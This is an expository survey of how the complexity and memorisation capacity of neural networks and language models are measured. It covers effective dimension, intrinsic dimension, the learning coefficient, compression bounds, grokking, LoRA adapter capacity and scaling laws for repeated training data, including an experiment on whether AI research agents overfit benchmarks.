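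The comparison works only between networks that fit the training data about equally well, because a network that has learned little can also have a low N_eff. N_eff also depends on how a network represents its function. For example, if the model y = abx is trained on inputs whose squares sum to 1, and each label equals its input, any weights with ab = 1 fit perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvatures at such a fit are a² + b² and zero. With α = 1, N_eff is 2/3 at a = b = 1 but 0.99 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the predictions are identical. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between layers. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only networks with the same parameterisation, but the two weight settings above share a parameterisation and still differ in N_eff. A penalty on large weights helps, since it favours a = b = 1 over a = 10 and b = 0.1.

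Curth and colleagues object that N_eff does not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n. Maddox and colleagues, however, report a fall in a linear example with 200 training examples, 20 features that are noisy copies of the label, and a growing number of pure-noise features. The formula supports the objection, because N_eff can fall only if the features shrink relative to α as p grows. N_eff could fall in a deep network, because training changes the features as well as the weights on them.

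### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measure dimension by restricting training. They randomly draw a network's D starting weights and a matrix with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only d numbers, which the matrix turns into changes to all D weights, so the network can move only within a d-dimensional flat slice of its weight space. They repeat this with increasing d, and the intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which validation accuracy reaches 90% of the ordinary network's.

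Suppose a toy problem has 1,000 weights, and its loss is zero exactly when the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on, until the last hundred sum to 10. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions. A random ten-dimensional slice of the weight space almost always meets that set, while a nine-dimensional slice almost always misses it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of conditions, and adding more weights to each group would not change it.

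On MNIST, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750, and a small convolutional network with 44,426 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 290. When Li, Farkhoor and colleagues varied the width and depth of the fully connected network, the number of weights changed by a factor of about 24, but the intrinsic dimension changed by only about a third. MNIST has 60,000 training images, or about 80 for each dimension the fully connected network used, which is well above the old rule of ten examples per dimension. Fitting 50,000 randomly labelled images took about 190,000 dimensions in a larger network, nearly four per image, so intrinsic dimension, unlike the VC dimension, can be used to distinguish learning from memorising.

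The 90% threshold is lenient, though. If the ordinary network is 98% accurate, the restricted one needs only 88%, which means six times as many errors. Matching the ordinary network fully would take more dimensions. But the slices are flat and random, and a better-chosen set of weights might contain a good solution with fewer dimensions. The method also needs validation labels and many training runs, so it uses some of the information that a measure of overfitting is meant to provide.

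### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures dimension by how fast the volume of near-optimal weight settings shrinks. If the volume of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible shrinks like ε^λ as ε falls, apart from logarithmic factors, λ is the learning coefficient. In an ordinary regression with two independent features, the near-optimal weights form an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the data can determine all D weights, λ is D/2. Redundant weights lower λ, which never exceeds D/2.

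For y = abx, suppose that the true slope is zero, that both weights lie between −1 and 1, and that x² averages 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the expected excess loss is (ab)²/2, which is at most ε when |ab| ≤ t, where t = √(2ε). The region where |ab| ≤ t is a cross around the two axes, and its area is

4t(1 + ln(1/t))

The area of the cross is proportional to √ε times a logarithm, so λ = 1/2, the same as for a model with one weight. Lowering ε a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.00005, takes t from 0.1 to 0.01 and shrinks the cross about sixfold, while the ellipse shrinks a hundredfold. If the true slope is 0.25, the near-optimal weights lie in thin strips along the curve ab = 0.25. Their area is proportional to √ε without the logarithm, so λ is again 1/2.

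When the true slope is zero, the loss (ab)²/2 has no curvature in any direction at a = b = 0, so N_eff is zero for every α. The learning coefficient is still 1/2, because large enough changes to both weights raise the loss even though the curvature is zero.

Watanabe proved that λ determines the expected error of Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. If some setting of the weights matches the true source, the expected excess log loss, in nats, approaches λ/n as n grows. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², this corresponds to an excess squared error of 2λσ²/n. For ordinary regression with p features, λ = p/2 gives σ²p/n, the usual least-squares formula for large n. For y = abx the excess squared error is σ²/n, so the second weight adds no error. For large n, the excess squared error is therefore σ² times the ratio of dimension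 to examples, with 2λ in place of the parameter count.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) estimates it around one trained solution. The method uses a noisy version of gradient descent to sample weight settings near the solution, with higher-loss settings less likely to be chosen. It then measures how much higher the samples' training loss is than the solution's, on average, and multiplies this difference by n/ln n. A direction that the data determine contributes about 1/2 to this product and a completely flat direction contributes nothing, so the estimate for y = abx would be close to 1/2.

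The law describes Bayesian averaging in the limit of many examples, whereas SGD returns one set of weights from a finite sample. λ also depends on the true function, which we do not know. Sampling settings, such as the step size and how strongly to hold the samples near the solution, can also change the estimate.

### Description length

We can also count the bits needed to describe a trained network. If we give hypotheses unequal weights P(h), fixed before seeing the data, ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the finite-space bound. A code that describes h in b bits corresponds to a weight of 2^(−b), so a network with a short description has a small bound, no matter how large the space it came from.

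The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has about 1.65 million weights, or 53 million bits at 32 bits each. With 50,000 images, the bound falls below 100% only if we can describe the network in about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), a 370-fold reduction. To guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points, the description must fit in about 1,400 bits, the size of 175 characters of ordinary text.

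PAC-Bayes bounds cover a random choice among many similar networks, so the weights need to be specified precisely only in the directions that affect predictions. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with about 471,000 weights to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They then searched for the largest amount of random noise they could add to each weight without losing much accuracy. The noisy network's description length was about 5,100 nats, or 0.13 bits per image. The resulting bound on the error was 16.1%, against a measured 3.4%. When they trained on random labels, which can't be predicted for new images, the bound exceeded 100%.

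*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* combines this approach with random subspaces. It trains only the coordinates within a subspace, rounds them to a few distinct values and encodes the result. This guaranteed an error below 12% on MNIST and below 59% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%. These guarantees are still far above the measured errors. They also apply to the compressed or noisy network, and hold for the original network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

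Wilson concludes from such results that it is better to keep a large hypothesis space, which can contain the truth, and combine it with a strong preference for simple functions that fit the data. Choosing a small space to prevent overfitting is, on this view, a mistake. Wilson also argues that benign overfitting and double descent need no new theory, because decades-old bounds already cover large spaces whose functions are weighted unequally, and linear models show both effects. Wilson still regards representation learning, in which a network learns its own features, as relatively distinctive of deep learning.

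The bounds guarantee that a network with a short description generalises, however large the space it was chosen from. They do not explain why SGD should find such networks, and a network's compressed size is measured only after training. The preference for simplicity also depends on the code used to describe the network. Any function is simple in a code designed around it, so the guarantee requires choosing the code before seeing the data, and a poor choice gives a useless bound even for a network that predicts well.

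### Research agents that reuse a benchmark

The same reasoning applies when researchers overfit a validation set by trying many models on it and keeping the best. The validation set then works like a second training set. In principle, a long enough search could memorise it, but studies of heavily used benchmarks have found that most improvements carry over to new data.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an explanation based on description length. They gave Claude Opus agents eight machine-learning tasks, ranging from census data to image classification and language modelling. An explorer agent trained a series of models and saw the validation score of each. After each new best score, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh reproducer agent then received only that summary and the training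 data. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. Without any summary, a reproducer matched only the explorer's first attempt.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary carries at most about 530 bits, too few to store the labels of 5,000 images in ten classes, which take about 16,600 bits. The reproducer's model may have millions of weights, but the reproducer fits them to the training data, and the validation data can influence them only through the summary.

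Bertran and colleagues tested this explanation by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell short of the explorer's validation result at all 38 of these, but at only 6 of the other 64.

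In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model it submitted beat the previous best. Its results on untouched data were as good as or slightly better than with full scores on all eight tasks. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers that end in a seventh improvement. The finite-space bound therefore applies directly to the explorer's own models. With 5,000 validation examples, it limits the gap to 2.4 percentage points at the first checkpoint and 4.7 at the seventh.

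Roth (2026), in *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?*, presents the work as explaining why progress on benchmarks has been real for human research communities as well as agents. The formal guarantee is narrower. It covers only the reproducer's model and assumes that the agents knew nothing about the validation data beforehand. With 32-token summaries, a 100,000-token vocabulary and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 20 percentage points. A language model has also read a great deal about standard datasets such as CIFAR-10, including which methods do well on them. Bertran and colleagues respond that the explorers improved over many attempts and that very short summaries failed, but they regard the question as open until someone repeats the test on data collected after the model's training.

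### Riemannian Dimension

A description of a network's weights need only cover the directions that its features occupy. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, build a bound on this idea for fully connected networks. Layer l has d_l units, and the features entering it are the outputs of the d_(l−1) units before it. Let r_l be the effective rank of those features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary enough to affect the output. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the generalisation gap is at most

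√( (1/n) Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) r_l )

where the sum runs over the layers. Each of the d_l units needs only r_l numbers, one for each occupied direction, which gives d_l r_l. Specifying which r_l directions the features occupy takes about d_(l−1) r_l more. The sum, with its logarithmic factors included, is the Riemannian Dimension. For two neighbouring layers of 4,096 units, the weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. If the features occupy 12 directions, the layer adds only about 98,000 to the sum.

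The prior weight P(h) of a single function is zero in a continuous space, so Li and Xu use the total prior weight of all functions that differ from the trained one by less than a tolerance. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the logarithm of the inverse of this total. The tolerance also determines which directions count towards the effective rank.

They trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10. In each MNIST network, the first two hidden layers had 2,048 units each and the other seven all had the same width. The table shows some of the results. The gap is the test error minus the training error, in percentage points.

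| Network | Total effective rank | Riemannian Dimension (millions) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 4,970 | 64.3 | 2.05 |
| MNIST, width 128 | 5,024 | 61.0 | 1.87 |
| MNIST, width 1,024 | 4,858 | 52.7 | 2.15 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 3,908 | 48.0 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 23,432 | 8.8 | 7.52 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 37,768 | 10.0 | 6.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 16,294 | 5.2 | 6.37 |
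| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6,925 | 2.6 | 5.76 |

As the width of the MNIST networks increased from 64 to 4,096, the number of weights rose from 6 million to 115 million, while the Riemannian Dimension fell by a quarter. The total effective rank fell from 4,970 to 3,908, after a small initial rise. Nearly all of that fall came from the second hidden layer, which has 2,048 units in every network. The generalization gap shows no trend with width, so on MNIST the measure correctly predicts that extra width does no harm, but it does not predict which network does best. On CIFAR-10, the total rank rose from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32 and then fell steeply in the deeper networks. The gap mostly narrowed with depth, even from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32, where the rank rose.

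The Riemannian Dimension values are too large for the bound to guarantee anything. With a Riemannian Dimension of 48 million and 60,000 training images, the square root of the dimension divided by the number of images is about 28, while the loss cannot exceed 1. For ResNet-110, the square root is about 7. The Riemannian Dimension is hundreds of times smaller than the VC dimension for the largest networks, and the bound is far below older ones based on the size of the weights, but the evidence for the bound is its trend.

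Computing the bound from the training data alone also requires a condition that nobody has verified. Without it, the theorem also needs the features of new inputs. Li and Xu assume that, for all weight settings at once, any direction the training features barely occupy is also nearly empty for new inputs. A unit that is inactive on every training image but strongly active on some new ones would break this assumption. They list proving it from simpler properties of the features as an open problem.

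The theory covers only fully connected networks, so for the ResNets Li and Xu also flatten each layer's output into one long vector and ignore the sharing of weights across the image. In ResNet-110 the effective rank of most layers is zero, even for the input images. This happens because the tolerance that minimises the bound is too coarse to distinguish the trained weights of those layers from zeros, not because the network ignores its input.

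### Do lower-dimensional features generalise better?

Allerbo and Schön use a closely related measure of complexity, 1 minus the average squared cosine between the feature vectors of two random inputs. If we scale the feature vectors to length 1, the average squared cosine is 1/R, where R is an effective rank of the kind that appears in benign overfitting. A complexity of 0.9 therefore corresponds to about ten occupied directions. For a neural network, the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, which change as the network trains, so Allerbo and Schön average the measure over training, weighting each step by how much it lowered the loss. If a network has complexity 0.5 while the loss falls from 1 to 0.1 and 0.9 while it falls from 0.1 to 0, its averaged complexity is 0.54.

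On this scale, the second descent disappears for neural networks on CIFAR-10 and for boosted trees, because the larger models end up with lower complexity. It remains for random Fourier features and random forests. The neural network result agrees with Li and Xu that larger networks can learn simpler representations. The measure needs no bound or tolerance, but it gives only the numerator of the ratio.

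Higher dimension can go with better prediction. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effective rank of the final-layer features in 52 networks already trained on ImageNet. After allowing for the number of weights, networks with higher rank were more accurate, with a partial correlation of 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was also higher in networks that reduced the rank more between their first and last layers.

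These results are compatible with Li and Xu's, because accuracy depends on approximation error as well as on the gap between training and test error. Features that occupy too few directions cannot separate a thousand classes, even if that gap is small. But the results do show that the network with the lowest feature rank is not always the best one.

### Explaining and predicting

In least-squares regression, we know p/n before collecting any labels and can use it to decide how much data to collect. For a trained network, we can measure the curvature and feature ranks only at the end of training. The learning coefficient depends on the true function, and measuring the intrinsic dimension requires the accuracy of the fully trained network. By then, a held-out test set estimates the true risk more directly and usually with less computation. We can use these measures to explain why one network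 memorised and another learned, but not to predict which will happen.

Some of these measures come closer to prediction than others. A description-length bound guarantees before training that any network that compresses to a given size will have a limited gap between training and test error. Yadav trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the effective rank of the final features significantly predicted final accuracy earlier in training than current accuracy did. The sample is small, and the prediction can only be made once training has begun.

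The learning coefficient λ allows a stronger test. If λ stayed fixed, an estimate of it from 10,000 examples would predict the excess error at 100,000, which should be a tenth as large. But with finite samples, the measured dimension can grow with the data. Maddox and colleagues found that N_eff rose as they added examples, both in a linear model and in a small Bayesian network, because more data determine more directions in parameter space. The dimension a network uses at 10,000 examples may therefore underestimate the dimension it will use at 100,000.

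## How many bits a language model can memorise

The dimension a network uses can grow with the data, so it helps to know the most it can memorise, however much data it is trained on. For language models, researchers measure this limit in bits. A language model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers let each position draw on earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately.

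### Training on random tokens

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carries 704 bits. No sequence contains information about another, so a model can predict its training sequences better than chance only by storing information about them.

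A model that gives a sequence probability q can encode it in −log₂ q bits, and the number of memorised bits is 704 minus this code length. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code length is 64 bits and the model has memorised 640 bits. A model with no information about the sequence would achieve a code this short with probability at most 2^(−640).

Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits for training sets of increasing size. At first the total rose in proportion to the number of sequences, because the models stored nearly all of them. Then it levelled off at the models' capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

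Like the VC dimension, capacity describes how much arbitrary data a model can fit. The VC dimension requires only one favourable set of inputs and allows any weights, whereas capacity measures how much typical random data a model stores through ordinary training. Capacity is closer to the effective model complexity of Nakkiran and colleagues, but measured in bits instead of examples.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Its weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so most of those bits hold no retrievable data. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

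The measured capacity does not tighten the finite-space bound. A model that can store any C bits must be able to represent at least about 2^C functions, so C is a lower limit on log₂|H|. The bound requires an upper limit, which for 32-bit weights is still 32 bits per parameter.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts a language model's typical loss on ordinary text at around one bit per token. A billion-parameter model that can store about 3.6 billion bits could then memorise at most about 3.6 billion tokens word for word. If it trained on a trillion tokens, it could store an average of only 0.0036 bits per token, although it could still memorise some passages in full.

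### From random strings to real text

A model can also predict a training sentence well because it has learned English, so a short code length alone does not show memorisation in real text. Morris and colleagues divide the information a model stores about a data set into generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about that particular data set. Random tokens have no process to learn, so everything the model stores about them is memorisation.

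For real text, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that has learned the general patterns. If the reference needs 90 bits to encode a training sentence and the model needs 60, the model has memorised 30 bits of it. A weaker reference that needs 120 bits would double the estimate, because the estimate would include some knowledge of English as memorisation. They therefore also use a stronger "oracle" reference model.

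They then trained models on text data sets of increasing size. Memorisation grew until the models' capacity was full, then fell. The test loss showed double descent, and its second fall began where the information in the data first exceeded the models' capacity. Their explanation is that a full model can no longer store each example separately, so it reduces its training loss further by storing patterns that many examples share. For example, suppose the data are sums of two three-digit numbers. Each answer takes about 11 bits to store, so 10,000 answers take about 110,000 bits and a million take about 11 million, while a rule for addition takes the same number of bits in both cases.

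In minimum-norm regression, the peak occurs where the number of features equals the number of examples. In a language model, it occurs where the model's capacity in bits roughly equals the information in the data in bits. The ratio of dimension to data therefore predicts where the peak will be only if both are measured in the same unit. For random sequences of 704 bits, capacity equals information at about 196 parameters per sequence. Predictable text carries fewer bits per token, so it takes more tokens to fill the same model.

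The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, covers hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also relates capacity and data size to membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a text was in the training set.

### How large a model must be to grok

The 2025 version of the paper called the change from memorising to generalising "grokking", but the 2026 abstract no longer uses the word. Grokking usually means that, within one training run, a model fits its training examples long before it predicts new ones. Song and Ye (2026) tested whether capacity determines when this happens in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*.

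Song and Ye trained small two-layer transformers to divide modulo a prime number p. For p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained on half of all possible divisions and tested on the other half. For p = 113, this gives 6,328 training examples, and memorising their answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured capacity by training on random labels and found 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise the answers.

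Grokking began only in models larger than the size at which memorising becomes possible. For several primes, the smallest models with near-perfect training and test accuracy had slightly fewer parameters than memorisation would need, so they must have found a more compact solution. Somewhat larger models could have memorised everything, but they also generalised without delay. Consistent grokking appeared only in still larger models.

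Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how many epochs (passes through the training data) each model took to generalise, and how many it took to fit random labels carrying the same number of bits. The time to memorise depended almost entirely on f, the information in the data divided by the model's capacity:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 e^(11.1f)

This gives about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the model and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A larger model has a smaller f, so it memorises much faster, while its time to generalise falls less steeply. Once memorising takes less time than generalising, the model fits the training data first and generalises later.

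Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the model size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which consistent grokking began. Grokking typically began with about 32% fewer parameters than predicted. Formulas fitted to these primes predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

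In these experiments, the ratio of data to capacity predicts how fast a model can memorise, and therefore whether it memorises before it generalises. The ratio does not predict poor final performance, because the models that grok also reach high test accuracy.

### Why the figures differ

Song and Ye measured a capacity of less than a quarter of 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, report 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of the United States. They count knowledge that a model can use flexibly, which is a stricter requirement than reproducing a fixed string.

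Training time has a large effect on how much a model memorises. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token experiment on a pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Song and Ye trained for at most 5,000 epochs, ending earlier if the loss stopped improving.

They also trained with a strong weight penalty and with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of certain units at each step, and both work against memorisation. Their score counts only one label per example and subtracts bits when the model is confidently wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues count a badly predicted sequence as zero. No experiment has shown how much each of these differences contributes.

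The optimiser matters even for a single layer of weights. In *Memory 1* (2026), Liu trained one linear layer to assign random labels from 40 classes. With 10, 20, 30 and 40 inputs, the layer memorised roughly 40, 80, 120 and 160 examples, or about half a bit per weight if each correct label counts as the full 5.3 bits. The plateau in examples memorised sloped upwards for the smallest layer and dipped for the largest, and Liu traced both effects to using the same learning rate for every size.

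Bits per parameter therefore depends on the training procedure and the form of the data as well as on the model. But when the architecture and training method were fixed, the capacity of Song and Ye's models was almost perfectly linear in parameter count (R² = 0.999), so parameter count was a good measure of capacity.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller data set. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small addition to them, called an adapter. LoRA adds a multiple of the matrix product BA to a weight matrix W, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is the adapter's rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Experimenters can therefore set the trainable capacity by choosing the rank.

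Thinking Machines trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on one instruction-following and one reasoning data set, and compared them with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. High-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind because they were underfitting. The higher the rank, the later this happened. Their loss kept falling after that, but they learned less from each further example. The runs used each example only once, so the loss on each new batch was measured on unseen text.

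The amount of information in a data set gives a rough idea of the adapter rank needed to memorise it. The total loss during the first pass through the data is an upper bound on the number of bits to be memorised. Ten million tokens at one bit each would take five million parameters to store, using Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B already has three million parameters.

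Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because the model learns only from a reward for each answer. Thinking Machines assume about one bit per answer, which gives 320,000 bits for 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. Rank-1 adapters did match full fine-tuning in this setting.

Tan and colleagues measured adapter capacity directly with random tokens. The table gives results for their model with 2.2 million parameters.

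| What training adjusts | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
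| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The adapter on MLP layers stored 1.5 times as many bits per parameter as the one on attention layers, although the two have almost the same number of parameters. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with about half a billion parameters, it stored more than four times as many. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter changes the representation at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts only through attention weights and averages over earlier positions. Thinking Machines also found that, in ordinary fine-tuning, adapters on attention layers did worse than adapters on MLP layers with about as many parameters.

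How much an adapter can store also depends on the fixed weights around it. On a randomly initialised model, the rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The scores from which this model computes its probabilities were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%, which limits the saving to about half of each token's 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues also trained a single multiplier on all the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same change.

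### Stored bits and useful bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much an adapter learns that helps on new examples, which its capacity for random data does not show. The measure is the total loss on the training labels, each taken just before the model trains on it, minus the number of training labels times the final model's average loss per test label. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels have a total loss of 300 bits on the first pass, and the final model's test loss is 0.2 bits per label, the excess description length is 300 − (1,000 × 0.2) = 100 bits.

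If the labels are coin flips, each takes about one bit to encode on the first pass, and no model can predict new ones with a lower average loss, so the excess description length is about zero. If training continues until the model has memorised all 1,000 labels, the test loss usually rises above one bit and the excess description length becomes negative, although the model now stores 1,000 bits.

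*Bits That Count* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses this measure to estimate the most predictive information that a given number of trainable parameters can absorb. These limits predicted when adapters would do worse than full fine-tuning. The paper also finds that bringing out an ability the model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes a single example is enough. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can achieve up to half of the performance gain from fine-tuning. The capacity a task requires therefore depends on both what the model already knows and the size of the data set.

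Ordinary fine-tuning can leave almost all of an adapter's capacity unused. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold more than four million bits. Its accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%, although a ratio of 1,100 parameters per example would suggest severe overfitting. They estimated how much it had memorised by measuring how much better it compressed its training answers than new ones, then subtracting the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. The result was about 193 bits in total, or a tenth of a bit per example.

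The same kind of adapter did memorise data that no rule could predict. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit identifiers among the training examples of another task. After three passes through the training set, the adapter had stored 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in an identifier that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. When they trained it by reinforcement learning instead, it stored none, because it never produced a correct identifier and so was never rewarded for one.

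A model with too little capacity may also predict poorly. Song and Ye's smallest models had low accuracy on both the training and the test data. Too much training data can even keep an adapter from storing what it otherwise would. Within 16,000 steps, a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the bits in 800 random sequences and 54% of those in 3,200. With 6,400 sequences, it encoded none of them in fewer than 704 bits.

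## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Models can memorise random tokens because they train on each sequence many times. Developers have usually trained large language models on so much text that a single epoch was enough, which leaves little room for overfitting. In a single epoch, the model computes its loss on each batch before it updates its weights on that batch, so the text is still new to it and the loss is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. Memorising the details of a passage doesn't lower the loss on later text unless the corpus contains copies of the passage.

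In a second epoch, the model has already trained on every token. If it stored 30 bits about a sentence the first time, its training loss on that sentence is 30 bits lower, but those bits don't lower its loss on new sentences. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text for varying numbers of epochs. More epochs always lowered the training loss, but the loss on new text fell and then rose.

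A model can overfit even in a single pass over its training text. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues in which adding parameters eventually raised the loss on new text after one pass over a fixed data set. But repeating the text makes overfitting much worse, and repetition is becoming hard to avoid. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pre-training (the initial training on general text) grows fourfold.

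### Scaling laws and the value of a repeat

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts a model's loss on new text from its size and the amount of training text. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. For N parameters and D training tokens, it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and the corpus are, because the next word is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. These two terms resemble approximation error and estimation error, except that B/D^β does not grow with the size of the model. The formula therefore always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, and it does not include the ratio of dimension to data.

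Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the law also gives the best N and D for a fixed amount of computing. The usual result is about 20 tokens per parameter.

The law assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it to repeated text by replacing D with a smaller amount of "effective data". Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, derive their formula by assuming that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction 1 − δ of the one before. With U unique tokens and R epochs, the effective data are

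U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

If δ is 0.1, four epochs on 200 million tokens are worth about 690 million fresh tokens, and no number of epochs is worth more than 2 billion. Each repeat is worth less than the last, but every term in the sum is positive, so under this law another epoch always lowers the predicted loss, if only slightly.

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that training for several epochs is beneficial, with diminishing returns. Some of their runs overfit, but according to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team left most of those runs out when fitting the law. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared 80 repeated runs with runs that trained once on the same unique tokens. In 21 cases the repeated run had the higher loss, by up to 3.21 bits per byte of text. No law of this type can predict that repetition will raise the loss, because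 the effective data are never less than U.

### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were fresh. The difference between the actual and predicted loss is the cost of repetition. It was larger for larger models and smaller corpora, and each extra epoch cost more than the last. Their simplest law describes this cost with one new constant, P:

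L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

In this formula, repeated tokens count in full as training data, but they also add a penalty proportional to the number of extra epochs times N/U, the classical ratio of parameters to unique tokens. With a single epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. Among the repeated runs, the formula with the penalty explained 95% of the variance in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data law.

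Lovelace and colleagues also let the exponent on N/U vary. They found 1.05 ± 0.19 under ordinary training and 1.33 ± 0.16 under stronger regularisation. An exponent above 1 means that doubling the ratio more than doubles the penalty, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they fitted the same formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, the exponent was only 0.58, so the penalty still grew with the ratio, but more slowly.

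Their most accurate law has four constants and gives R − 1, N and U separate exponents of about 1.68, 1.35 and −0.85. The table gives its results for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. Together, the terms E and A/N^α add about 2.5 nats per token in every row.

| Epochs | Cost of too little text | Penalty for repetition | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
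| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

Up to eight epochs, the extra training helps the model more than overfitting hurts it. By 16 epochs the overfitting penalty has more than tripled and the loss is rising, although it is still well below its value after one epoch.

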